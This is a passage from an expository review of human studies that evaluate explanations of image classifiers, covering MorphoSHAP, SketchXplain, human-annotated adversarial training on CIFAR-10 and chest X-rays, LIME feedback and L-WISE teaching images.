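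More trust is useful only if people place it in correct predictions. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 pictures right, and people accept 70% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, including 14 of its 20 mistakes. If a more attractive explanation raises the acceptance rate to 90% for all answers, they accept 18 mistakes. They trust the classifier more but are no better at telling when it is wrong. An explanation that improved understanding would make people accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the mistakes. We can't tell from the students' ratings whether this happened, because nobody asked the students to predict an output or find an error.

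People's preferences can also differ from their performance. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) introduces a method that divides an image into shapes, such as circles and long thin regions, and estimates how much each contributed to the class score. Its study had 43 participants and 976 trials. In one task, people saw only the parts of a photograph that an explanation had kept, and guessed what the object was. In another, they saw several explanations side by side and chose the most interpretable.

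| Method | Guessed the object | Chosen as most interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT, an older region-based method | 85.6% | 24.6% |

People chose MorphoSHAP four times as often as Grad-CAM, but they guessed objects correctly 2 points more often with Grad-CAM. That difference is probably too small to mean anything with this many trials. People responded fastest with MorphoSHAP, taking a median of 6.78 seconds per image.

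The guessing task is also a poor test of whether people understand the classifier, because it measures whether the visible parts of the photograph are enough for a person to recognise the object. Like the box tests, it therefore favours maps that keep the whole object, even if the network relied on the background. Prabhakaran and colleagues call the task forward simulation, a term that usually means predicting a model's output. Here people named the object instead, which gives a different answer whenever the classifier is wrong.

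An explanation that people interpret quickly can also mislead them. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turns a photograph into a simple line drawing that explains the classifier's answer. In its studies of facial expressions, people interpreted the drawings faster than saliency maps. In a separate test on skin lesions, the drawings were better at helping lay people make a diagnosis. But the method adjusts the strokes to make the drawing resemble both the photograph and the predicted label, as measured by CLIP. If the classifier wrongly labels a neutral face "sad", this process will pull the drawing towards a sad face. The drawing could then be quick to read and convincing while hiding the mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe the drawings as a rationalisation of the prediction that goes beyond what the original network computes.

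### Asking people whether an altered image has changed class

Woods and colleagues also had people use adversarial images to improve the network. Adversarial training assumes that a perturbation never changes what a picture shows, which is reasonable only while the perturbations are small. A larger one may make a cat look like a dog, and training the network to still label the picture a cat would teach it something false. Woods and colleagues therefore asked people to decide what the perturbed pictures showed.

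Their program altered each training image until the network gave a wrong class a probability at least 50 percentage points higher than any other class. An annotator then marked the altered image as still in its original class, no longer in it, or uncertain. The researchers added the images marked as still in their original class to the training data, with their original labels, and trained a new network from scratch.

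On CIFAR-10, one annotator judged 730 images and another judged 2,107. They gave the same answer for 72 (68%) of the 106 images they both judged. Of the 2,731 different images, the annotators marked 1,331 (49%) as unchanged, meaning that a person still saw the original object although the network was confident that it was something else. Even for a robust network like this one, which had an accuracy of 82.5%, a large rise in a class's score doesn't guarantee that people will see that class.

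The effect on the new networks was small. The robustness area measures how well accuracy holds up as attacks get larger.

| Training data | Accuracy | Robustness area |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 0.0129 |
| With 448 annotated images | 82.7% | 0.0128 |
| With 1,331 annotated images | 82.6% | 0.0133 |

The larger set of annotations added only 2.7% more images to the training set and increased the robustness area by about 3%, or 0.0004. This increase is probably real, because robustness areas typically varied by about 0.0001 between similar training runs.

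The chest X-ray experiment showed a larger effect and included a control. The training set had only 199 X-rays. An annotator judged altered versions of 150 of them and marked 46 as unchanged. Adding these 46 to the training set raised the robustness area from 0.00057 to 0.00095. The researchers then trained another network with 46 images picked from the 150 without regard to the annotator's answers. Its robustness area was 0.00049, slightly below the original. On average, 46 images picked this way would include only about 14 that the annotator had marked as unchanged, so most of the added labels were doubtful.

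This control suggests that the annotator's judgements mattered, not just the extra images. But the researchers measured robustness on only 48 test X-rays and caution that noise may have inflated the gain.

The experiment shows that people can give useful feedback on adversarial images, but it doesn't show that they understood the network. An annotator only has to decide whether a picture still shows a cat, and doesn't need to know why the network classified it differently. Someone who understood the network's error could do more, such as asking for new photographs that break a false association.

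Woods and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with LIME that comes closer to this, although it used text. A classifier sorted messages into those about atheism and those about Christianity, and LIME marked the words that had influenced each answer. Workers with no background in machine learning picked out the marked words that should have been irrelevant, and the researchers removed those words and retrained the classifier. After several rounds, its accuracy on real-world text had risen from about 57% to about 70%. The workers had to recognise bad reasons for an answer, which requires some insight into what the classifier was doing. There is no equally simple way to do this with images, because researchers can't delete "striped fur" from photographs the way they can delete a word from text.

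### Teaching people with enhanced images

Perturbations from robust networks can also help people learn to classify images themselves. In *L-WISE* (2025), Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues used a robust network to alter training pictures so that they looked more typical of their correct class. This is close to a positive adversarial explanation for the true label, such as a change that gives a pictured sandwich a visible filling. Talbot and colleagues also used the network to estimate how hard each picture would be for a person, and chose the training pictures accordingly.

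Participants learned to sort natural photographs, images of skin lesions or microscope images of tissue. The researchers then tested them on randomly chosen, unaltered pictures. Those who trained with the network's help had an accuracy gain 33% to 72% larger than the control group's, depending on the task, and their training took 20% to 23% less time.

This result is stronger evidence than a high rating because people had to apply what they learned to new, unaltered pictures. It also adds to the finding by Gaziv and colleagues that people can recognise the target class of a robust network's perturbation. If the perturbations exaggerated only meaningless patterns, they would be unlikely to help anyone identify a real skin lesion. However, part of the improvement may come from the choice of training pictures rather than from the altered images.

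L-WISE helps people learn about the classes, whereas an explanation should help them understand the classifier. These goals overlap when the network relies on features that really distinguish the classes, but differ when it relies on a shortcut, such as a ruler that doctors often place beside suspicious lesions. A picture that added a ruler would be useless for teaching diagnosis, but a user would need to see it to understand the network's mistakes. A student could therefore become much better at diagnosing skin lesions without being able to predict which ones the network will get wrong.
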